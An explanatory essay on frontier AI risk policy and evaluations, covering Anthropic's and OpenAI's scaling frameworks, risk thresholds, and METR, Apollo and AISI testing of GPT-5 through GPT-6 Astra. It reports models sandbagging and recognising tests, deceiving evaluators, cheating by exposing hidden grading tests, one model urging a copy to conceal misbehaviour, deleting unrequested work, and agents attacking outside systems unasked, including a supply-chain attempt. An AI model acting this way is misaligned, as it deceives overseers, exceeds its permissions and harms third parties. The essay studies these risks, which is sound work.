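Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, came closer to a promise about risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy set out the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level of capability, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The company replaced this approach in February 2026.

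Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in positions where it could do lasting damage, and automated research. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't cause a catastrophe, but it does not commit to meeting that standard if others don't. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

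Anthropic has committed to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay must last as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If rivals are close, this commitment doesn't apply, though Anthropic can still choose to pause.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic has promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk because of rival models. OpenAI's framework does not weigh risks against benefits in this way. But Anthropic sets no maximum acceptable risk either, and its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether to go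 ahead. The board and a separate trust must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

A model can cross the threshold for automated AI research in either of two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible main cause and further acceleration likely. Double the rate means two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes training three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring

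9 × 9 = 81

times. This is a much higher bar than doubling how much each researcher gets done.

METR came close to measuring this when its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal work. They found that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The interval includes values above and below the threshold of 2, so the measurement alone could not establish whether Anthropic had crossed it. After METR published its findings on 5 November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

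On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold, which is its most important one for capabilities. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The word "expect" in the policy allows this, which makes the threshold more useful as a warning because safeguards take time to build.

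Crossing this threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company's own plan at this level includes ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. If Anthropic removes important information from the public version of a Risk Report, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment of it.

### Rules and proposals that ask for an acceptable level of risk

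The main alternative is a *risk threshold*, which sets how likely a given harm is allowed to be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than some number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. For now, they recommend that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk.

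Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) develop a similar idea in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer would state a risk tolerance and derive pairs of thresholds from it, one for how dangerous the model is and one for how well the safeguards must work at that level of danger. For its High level, OpenAI would have to publish how often monitoring must catch a would-be attacker and show that this rate keeps the total risk within the tolerance.

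Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define and justify criteria for when a serious risk is acceptable, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if the model meets the criteria. The code does not specify a probability, and companies can write their criteria as levels of capability.

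OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the European code and a Californian law. The framework covers any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a threshold far below the level of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", which it describes in tiers of what a model can do. The top tier for cyberattacks closely follows OpenAI's existing definition of Critical. The framework also has tiers for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework lacks, although OpenAI calls most of them exploratory.

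The European rule requires companies to explain their decisions in writing and to state the conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. Each company still chooses how much risk the public will bear, although Russell wanted governments to make that choice.

### Which kind of threshold is better

The usual argument for capability thresholds is that people can test what a model can do, whereas any probability of catastrophe is a guess. A company can also run the tests before anyone gets hurt.

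In practice, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement as well as measurement. OpenAI's advisory group makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, and the company began treating Astra as possibly Critical because it couldn't rule out that it was. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that it was becoming difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of its AI research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it wanted. Capability tests are still better evidence than a guess at the odds of extinction, but they depend on judgement more than the argument suggests, especially when a model is close to a threshold.

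The argument for risk thresholds is that capability alone doesn't determine how dangerous a release is. A Critical model might be fairly safe if only 50 trusted security teams have it, but very dangerous if anyone can download its weights. Every capability threshold also depends on a judgment about risk. When OpenAI set its High threshold for biology at the ability to help beginners, it implicitly judged that helping experts was tolerable without the same safeguards.

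The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives an idea of what making that opinion explicit would involve. Its influenza scenario resembles OpenAI's High level for biology but is more demanding. With safeguards, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.4% in that scenario, against a baseline of 0.3%. Taking the medians at face value, the safeguards leave an extra risk of 0.1 percentage points, or

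0.1% × 100,000 = 100

expected deaths per year at the very least. A regulator could debate whether the benefits of AI are worth that. A finding that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk gives the regulator nothing comparable to debate.

### Turning "Critical, with safeguards" into a probability

Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity is a good example of how hard it is to convert a risk rating into a probability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It gives some evidence for this, but no probability.

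Estimating the risk from misuse would require knowing how many capable attackers will try to use the model in a year, and how likely each is to get past the model's refusals and then the monitoring. It would also require knowing how likely the model's help is to lead to a successful attack that would not otherwise have happened, and how likely such an attack is to cause severe harm.

OpenAI published a number for one of these steps. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, so 8.5% got through. Real attackers can try again. If each attempt were independent and as likely to work as those in the tests, someone who made ten would have a

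1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

chance of getting at least one past the refusals. The true figure could be lower, because a model that refuses once may keep refusing, or higher, because attackers learn from failure.

The remaining inputs here are invented. Suppose 200 capable groups try in a year, the other safeguards miss 5% of those who get past the refusals, 2% of the groups that remain succeed in an attack they could not have managed otherwise, and 1% of those attacks cause severe harm. The annual risk is then about

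200 × 59% × 5% × 2% × 1% ≈ 0.12%

or one in 850. If the other safeguards miss half of the attackers, the risk rises to about 1.2%. If they miss one in 1,000, it falls to about one in 42,000. Changing a single input moves the answer from far above Miller's limit of one in 10,000 to well below it, even though the model's capability and its refusal rate stay the same.

The figures for attackers and damage would have to come from outside the company, for example from police, insurers and intelligence agencies, but OpenAI can test how often its safeguards fail by paying skilled people to attack them. An honest estimate would still be a wide range, but publishing the failure rate would narrow it more than another capability test could.

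Misalignment risk is harder to quantify. In one set of tests, Astra never tried to break into the systems around it. When testers see no failures in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand trials without a failure would only show a rate below about 0.3% per task, and showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials. Even then, the result would apply to real work only if the tests resembled that work and the model didn't behave better because it recognised that it was being tested.

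These difficulties are a good reason not to base a release decision on a single number. A company that wants to release a model could also choose optimistic inputs, and a figure like one in 42,000 would look far more certain than it is. But the difficulties are a weaker reason to publish no estimates at all. OpenAI already says it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If it published those estimates as ranges, with their inputs, outsiders could see which inputs they disagreed with and compare the results with their own risk limits.

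## What testing of the GPT-5 models found

METR spent three weeks testing GPT-5 before OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. Until then, people outside the company who estimated the odds of a catastrophe from GPT-5 had to guess its abilities. METR could measure some of them, read some of the model's written reasoning and question OpenAI about its training.

### METR's assessment of GPT-5

METR looked at three dangers from a model acting by itself:

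- *Automating AI research*, which METR defined as making AI researchers more than ten times as fast.
- *Rogue replication*, in which a model gets the resources it needs to run without people, and keeps people from shutting it down.
- *Sabotage*, which includes misleading researchers about what it can do and undermining further AI development.

METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be capable of any of these, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's report on the model's abilities and safety tests. METR called its conclusions tentative, but thought they would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, to GPT-5.

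In a later report, METR explained what a model would need to be this dangerous. A tenfold speed-up would probably require AI to do almost all of the engineering with very little human checking. The reason is that reviewing and correcting AI-written code in detail probably takes more than a tenth as long as writing it, at least in some areas. If checking took 15% as long, researchers could speed up at most

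1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7

times, even if the AI wrote its code instantly. To replicate, a model would have to carry out complex operations reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to find it.

There was also some evidence that success in tests overstates how useful AI is in real work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it didn't measure GPT-5.

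### What a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes means

METR's main measurement was the time horizon. To measure it, METR gives a model well over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks while it times them. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success on a task from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

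METR estimated that GPT-5 would succeed about half the time on tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes. That time measures the difficulty of the tasks, and when GPT-5 succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person. Its success rate also varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people METR timed are experienced but new to the project, so two hours of their work is closer to two hours from a new employee than from someone who knows the code well.

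GPT-5 was reliable only on much shorter tasks. METR put its 80% time horizon at 26 minutes. Those two points are enough to reconstruct the curve approximately. For a task that takes a person *t* minutes,

odds of success ≈ (137 / t)^0.83

The formula gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance of success on tasks that take a person eight hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would need many more tasks, so the half-minute figure is a rough extrapolation.

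Reliability matters a great deal for rogue replication. If a plan had 20 steps of 26 minutes each, and each step had an 80% chance of success, the plan would succeed about 1% of the time (0.8^20) if every step had to work the first time. A model that could notice its mistakes and try again would do better, but a model trying to avoid detection can't always try again.

The estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about one hour to four and a half. When METR enlarged and corrected its set of tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The new figure is inside the old interval, and METR's conclusion didn't depend on the exact number. METR was reassured because GPT-5 was about as good as the trend across earlier models predicted, and this level seemed far below what the three dangers would require.

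### What METR had to take on trust

A low score is reassuring only if the model was trying, so METR used another AI model to check the reasoning in 789 of GPT-5's test runs for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. METR found no clear evidence of it. When people read some of the reasoning, they found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach in response. In one case it correctly named the METR task it was working on.

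Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a similar difficulty. GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of Apollo's runs, which were meant to provoke deception. That was half the rate of o3. But GPT-5 often reasoned about the purpose of the test, and OpenAI reports that it was less likely to mention being tested in the runs where it deceived. Some of its honesty may therefore have depended on recognizing that it was being tested.

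To cover what its tests couldn't, METR gave OpenAI a checklist of assumptions that had to be true for the results to mean much. OpenAI's answers included the following:

- It had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.
- It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The abilities METR measured were in line with the increase in effective training compute.
- It knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance.

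These answers are valuable because OpenAI knows things about the training that no outside test can reveal. But they also mean that the case for GPT-5's safety depends partly on OpenAI's honesty. The public can't read the full answers because METR removed some details of the checklist from its report. METR also removed longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that none of the removals affected the conclusions.

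METR also conceded that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed when it got access, because the model could do harm inside OpenAI or after being stolen. An assessment just before release can still keep a dangerous model from the public, but for the dangers METR was studying, developers need the assessment before or during training. This is why METR wanted its conclusions to cover somewhat stronger models too.

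### OpenAI's own ratings for GPT-5

METR's conclusions didn't cover biological misuse. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology as a precaution, mainly to be ready for stronger updates. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm, but described it as "on the cusp" of being able to. Two layers of automated monitoring checked all of the model's traffic for dangerous biological content.

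GPT-5 was barely more capable in biology than o3. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested both models on virology problems. GPT-5 scored 41% and o3 scored 42%, while human experts averaged about 23%. GPT-5 did worse than experts on a test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures in writing. The laboratory trial in which AI failed to help novices suggests that test scores like these exaggerated the danger.

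GPT-5 was below the High level in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It completed none of OpenAI's five simulated network attacks without hints. In tests by Pattern Labs, an outside security company, it solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It scored 2% on OpenAI's test of 20 research problems, each of which had taken an OpenAI team more than a day to solve.

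### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a forecast for the next six months

In November 2025, METR assessed the programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. This was a small improvement on GPT-5, well within the margin METR had allowed in August. The more important question for METR was how capable OpenAI's models, including unreleased ones, could become over the next six months.

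METR's forecast was deliberately pessimistic. It estimated a range of growth rates from OpenAI's past models, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had privately reached the current level 60 days earlier, and took a result near the top of the range. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable calculations would give a result below 20 hours.

METR judged that even a model with a 20-hour time horizon would not be capable enough for a tenfold research speed-up or rogue replication. Such a model would probably still fail at tasks like rebuilding a video game just by playing it, if they took an expert more than 20 hours. Existing agents could solve hard programming problems yet make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR concluded that the overall risk of AI takeover from models on this trend was very low.

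The claim that 20 hours is safe is harder to check than the calculation of the 20-hour limit. METR based that claim on how weaker agents had performed in real work. The forecast also assumed no major breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power, and METR said it could not rule out either.

The November assessment covered less than the one in August. METR left out general sabotage of AI companies because it had struggled to decide which kinds to include and thought a convincing answer might need much closer cooperation with the developer. It had not verified OpenAI's answers to the checklist. METR also had to work quickly. On 12 November OpenAI warned it that a bug might have affected the results, so METR repeated its tests and sent OpenAI a draft two days later.

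### GPT-5.6 Sol and a measurement that stopped working

GPT-5.6 Sol was far more capable, but its estimated time horizon depends much more on how METR treats cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 2 h 42 min | 11.3 h (95% interval 5 to 40 h) |
| Discard those attempts | Not reported | 71 h (95% interval 13 to 11,400 h) |
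| Count it as success | About 3 h 50 min | More than 270 h |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In some tasks, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

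When a model cheats, nobody learns whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the attempt as either a failure or a success requires an assumption. This mattered little for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because METR confirmed cheating in only 14 of 385 runs. For Sol, throwing out the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about a model this capable. As a result, the upper end of the interval reached 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

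Even an honest model would have been hard to measure at this level. METR's newer set of tasks has only 31 that take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on 5 of those and estimated how long the rest would take. It warns that any time horizon above 16 hours measured with these tasks is unreliable.

METR therefore relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI ability. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. This conclusion is weaker than the one about GPT-5, because a model could speed up researchers a great deal without replacing them, and because METR gave no margin for further improvement this time.

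OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol High, but not Critical, in biology and cybersecurity, and below High in self-improvement. To test whether Sol was Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI had it search for security flaws in widely used, well-protected software, sometimes for several days. Sol found promising flaws and got partial control over some of the programs, but never produced a complete working attack. According to OpenAI, Sol's main weakness was judging which flaws were worth pursuing and turning them into something usable.

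Outside testers also found strong but incomplete abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Sol on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it was inside, though real networks are larger and more complicated than the simulation. Irregular, a security company, tested whether Sol could find and exploit unknown flaws in current products. Sol succeeded in 4 of 67 hard challenges and none of the 9 hardest.

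Sol therefore lacked only the last part of what a Critical attack requires, while GPT-5 had failed at much simpler ones. OpenAI published this rating on 9 July 2026, and 29 days later it could no longer rule out that the next model, Astra, was Critical.

In biology, Sol scored below OpenAI's indicative thresholds on all three tests for the Critical level, which covered protein and DNA design. On one of them, predicting which versions of a virus's protein shell would work, it scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.6. SecureBio still concluded that Sol could substantially help some people, such as laboratory experts with little computing experience.

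### Häggström's objection to testing

Häggström published his doubts about safety testing the day before GPT-5's release. He argued that tests can't cover every situation, noting that people kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. He also argued that because a model might deceive its testers, testing is circular and therefore "strictly speaking, useless".

He also objected that testers have to work with a model before they can check whether it is good at manipulating people, and that they may be as easy to manipulate as anyone else. He thought it impossible to verify in advance that the testers were safe.

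METR's results partly answer the point about coverage, because a tester doesn't have to try every situation to show that a model is far too weak for a particular plan. If GPT-5 usually fails at a day's worth of ordinary programming, it is unlikely to be able to run a secret network of rented computers for months. Testers can still underestimate a model if they haven't found the best way to use it, so METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with different *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The alternatives seemed to do worse than METR's own scaffold. The later 55% increase in GPT-5's time horizon suggests that the first tests did miss something, but GPT-5 would have had to be many times more capable to change the conclusion.

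The charge of circularity is harder to answer. METR's best argument was that some of its evidence didn't depend on GPT-5's cooperation. GPT-5's scores fitted the trend set by older models and matched what OpenAI expected from the training compute. To get these scores by sandbagging, a much more capable model would have had to perform at almost exactly the expected level and leave no clear sign of the plan in its reasoning. In OpenAI's system card, METR says this is probably well beyond current models, but acknowledges that it took no rigorous countermeasures and that a sufficiently capable model could defeat the tests on purpose.

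There was some evidence that a model trying to deceive a monitor would reveal this in its reasoning. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) found that models asked to fool a monitor about which science problem they were solving nearly always wrote their plan prominently in their reasoning. But a small model that METR trained directly against a monitor learned to fool it, so it mattered that OpenAI said it had not trained GPT-5 to hide its reasoning.

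By November, METR thought that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily tell when it was in one of METR's tests, and said it had no great way to rule out deliberate underperformance. An automated monitor checked 51 transcripts of the model's reasoning for sandbagging, and people who reviewed the 7 it flagged decided that all were false alarms. The same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it was equally good at catching the real thing, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only sandbagging in more than about

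3 / (51 × 0.79) ≈ 7%

of runs. METR reviewed another 30 transcripts by hand and found nothing suspicious there either, but this was a small check for such an important assumption.

Häggström's objection was overstated when he made it in August 2025, because GPT-5 could have been hiding dangerous abilities only if its skill had made a large, unexplained jump. The objection is more convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR saw the model reason about the test environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

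METR took some comfort from these incidents. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught Sol cheating and hiding its misbehaviour, the monitoring would probably also catch a more serious plot. OpenAI found many cases of crude misbehaviour in its own offices. In one, a user told Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking. Catching mistakes like this is only weak evidence that OpenAI would catch a careful model. METR acknowledged this, saying it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might just have learned to avoid detection.

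Other results for Sol are ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI reports that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognized the tests less often, or it may have recognized them without mentioning it. Sol was also slightly better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning when asked to, with a success rate of 1.3% in medium-length cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. That rate is still very low, and the UK AI Security Institute found that monitors with access to Sol's reasoning remained effective.

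METR largely agrees with Häggström that testing before release comes too late to protect the testers. It has started to assess whole companies instead, including the agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a later progress report, METR (2026) called regular assessments of this kind much more promising for misalignment than judging one model at its release. They still don't remove the risk to whoever works with a new model first.

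### Which forecasts the results support

GPT-5 turned out much closer to what the relaxed forecasters expected than to what the worried ones feared. The writer who didn't think it would "be that good" was right about its ability to do research independently. PauseAI's view that most of the next models would not be an existential threat also fits the evidence. Miller had listed several surprises that might make GPT-5 deadly, such as being close to superhuman or devious enough to pass its tests. METR found nothing close to superhuman ability and no clear sign of such deviousness.

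Test results can't confirm Miller's one in 10,000, because "unlikely" isn't a probability. They can show roughly how far someone should have moved. Say a person began with the commenter's 1%, applied it to loss of control, and thought that a GPT-5 heading for catastrophe had a 5% chance of getting through METR's checks unnoticed. A harmless GPT-5 would almost always get through. After the reassuring result, the risk is

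(1% × 5%) / (1% × 5% + 99%) ≈ 0.05%

or one in 2,000. Someone who agrees with Häggström might put the chance of a dangerous model getting through at 50%, and would be left with 0.5%. Starting from the 13.5% that Tallinn's rule gave for GPT-5, the same two assumptions leave 0.8% and 7%. Tallinn's rule was about a model with a hundred times the compute of GPT-4, though, so METR's results don't show that he was wrong about that one.

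An estimate between Miller's figure and about one in 1,000 seems reasonable for the loss-of-control risk from the first GPT-5. The low end depends on METR's checks being good or the risk being small to begin with. The risk from misuse is less certain, because OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5 would help a beginner make a biological weapon.

GPT-5.6 Sol is beyond what METR's verdict on GPT-5 was meant to cover. On the newer set of tasks, o3 has a time horizon of 121 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 214. Another improvement of the same proportion would give

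214 × (214 / 121) ≈ 378 minutes

or about 6.3 hours. METR's lowest estimate for Sol is 11.3 hours. Its interval begins at 5 hours, so Sol could still be inside the margin, but that is not the likeliest reading. METR's November forecast doesn't cover Sol either, as it ran only until the spring of 2026.

Sol may still have been safe to release. METR didn't think it could automate AI research, and OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient. But someone repeating the calculation for Sol should use a higher starting risk, because Sol is more capable. They should also use a higher chance that a dangerous model would pass testing, because METR's main measurement was no longer reliable. For cyberattacks, the case that Sol is safe depends much more on whether OpenAI's safeguards work than the case for GPT-5 did, which rested mostly on that model's lack of skill.

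## What testing and incidents showed about GPT-6 class models

GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The case for releasing it therefore depends on its safeguards and on whether it stays within its instructions. OpenAI found that Astra is more reliable than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its instructions, but British government testers found it less reliable than Sol in one important setting.

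### How well Astra can attack computer systems

Two of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for each step towards taking control. ExploitGym uses 869 flaws in a wider range of software and counts only complete attacks. OpenAI ran both tests without the safeguards included in the versions its customers use. The scores below come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives no cybersecurity scores for Google's models.

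| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | Not given | 70% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| ExploitBench with flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% | Not given | Not given |
| SRE-Bench (working out what a program does without its source code) | 88.0% | 55.9% | Not given | 12.5% |

The perfect score may overstate Astra's ability, because its training data could have included descriptions of the flaws. In one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control. OpenAI therefore built the newer version of ExploitBench from 20 serious flaws that became public too recently to be in Astra's training data. Astra did seven times as well as Sol on these, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

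OpenAI also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system while security experts supervised without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

Irregular, the security company that had tested Sol, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while Sol had solved 34, but Astra did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI had given Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular tested it without public internet access, which may explain part of the difference. Flaws in less protected products can still be serious. One that Astra found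 would let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used cloud database. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes another that let a phone app change or delete text messages when it only had permission to read them.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it predicted no model released in 2026 would break into. AISI had planted a way into its earlier networks, but not into this one. It told the models to take control of the research section and left them to work out how.

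GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that it completed, and Sol failed in every run. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. If those runs were independent, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is above

0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%

A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168.

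The network was easier to attack than a well-run real one in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's Windows protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Most importantly, nobody was watching the network and responding to attacks. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on security, warned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought that Zero Energy might be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The result is much stronger evidence of danger to the many organisations that don't monitor their networks closely than to those that do.

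### Biology and AI research

Like Sol, Astra is High in biology. To check whether Astra was close to Critical, OpenAI used four tests, three of them new, of how well a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments.

| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | Sol's score | OpenAI's indicator of Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which versions of a virus's protein shell would work | 0.528 | 0.529 | 0.600 |
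| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells through proteins from different mammals | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations would appear in an evolving virus that infects bacteria, and in its host's DNA (lower is better) | 12.58 | Not given | 9.40 |

Astra came closest to the indicator on the virus shell test, where it was no better than Sol. It clearly improved on Sol only on the human protein test. OpenAI set the three new indicators partly by surveying 14 outside experts and expects to revise its methods, so Astra's remaining distance from the indicators is a poor basis for predicting how many more models it will take to reach Critical.

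Other tests showed more progress. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, recorded its highest score yet on virology problems, 57.8%. Unrestricted Astra could also rebuild specialised biological AI models from published papers. Its versions reached 83% of the original performance on average, compared with 69% for Sol's. This suggests that Astra has improved more at the computing side of biology than at predicting what living things will do.

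OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement. On one test, the model had to find bugs in 41 of OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78%), a score OpenAI considers below the level that would indicate High capability.

OpenAI's rating comes from giving one model a set of tasks. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic measured how fast the company's models are improving, which is the outcome people worry about. Its estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate is compatible with OpenAI's rating, because models can speed up researchers without replacing them. METR's evidence is more relevant to whether AI will make dangerous successors arrive sooner, but it is only indirect evidence about Astra. Outsiders also can't fully check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found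 most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

### The Hugging Face breach and other incidents

In July 2026, Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents came from one of its own internal cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). They had been working on difficult ExploitGym problems. The agents ran on models earlier than GPT-6 Astra, which had no part in the attack. The damage was far below the scale of a catastrophe, but the agents attacked another company's real systems without being asked to.

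Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It isolated its training systems more strictly, expanded monitoring and set a higher standard for its models' behaviour. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August. OpenAI believes the safeguards in place at the time on the models available to customers would have prevented the breach. If so, a model can be more dangerous during internal testing than after its release.

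Other testers had similar problems that month. Two reported that leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to break into other organisations' systems and sometimes succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems because a testing environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

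In tests by AISI, one of the two testers, AI agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber safeguards off, took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of a public software project. This was part of a *supply-chain attack*, in which the attacker slips harmful code into software that the real target uses.

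AISI reports in its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the attempts failed and that it knows of no harm. AISI isn't sure how far Mythos 5 understood that the people were real. According to OpenAI, one of Sol's two actions was to make a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet, but the setup didn't work. The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

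In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website for health insurance statistics and opened non-public files. These incidents show that models of roughly this class sometimes attack outsiders without anyone telling them to. How often this happens is unknown, because nobody has counted the tests in which nothing went wrong.

### Safeguards and the staged release

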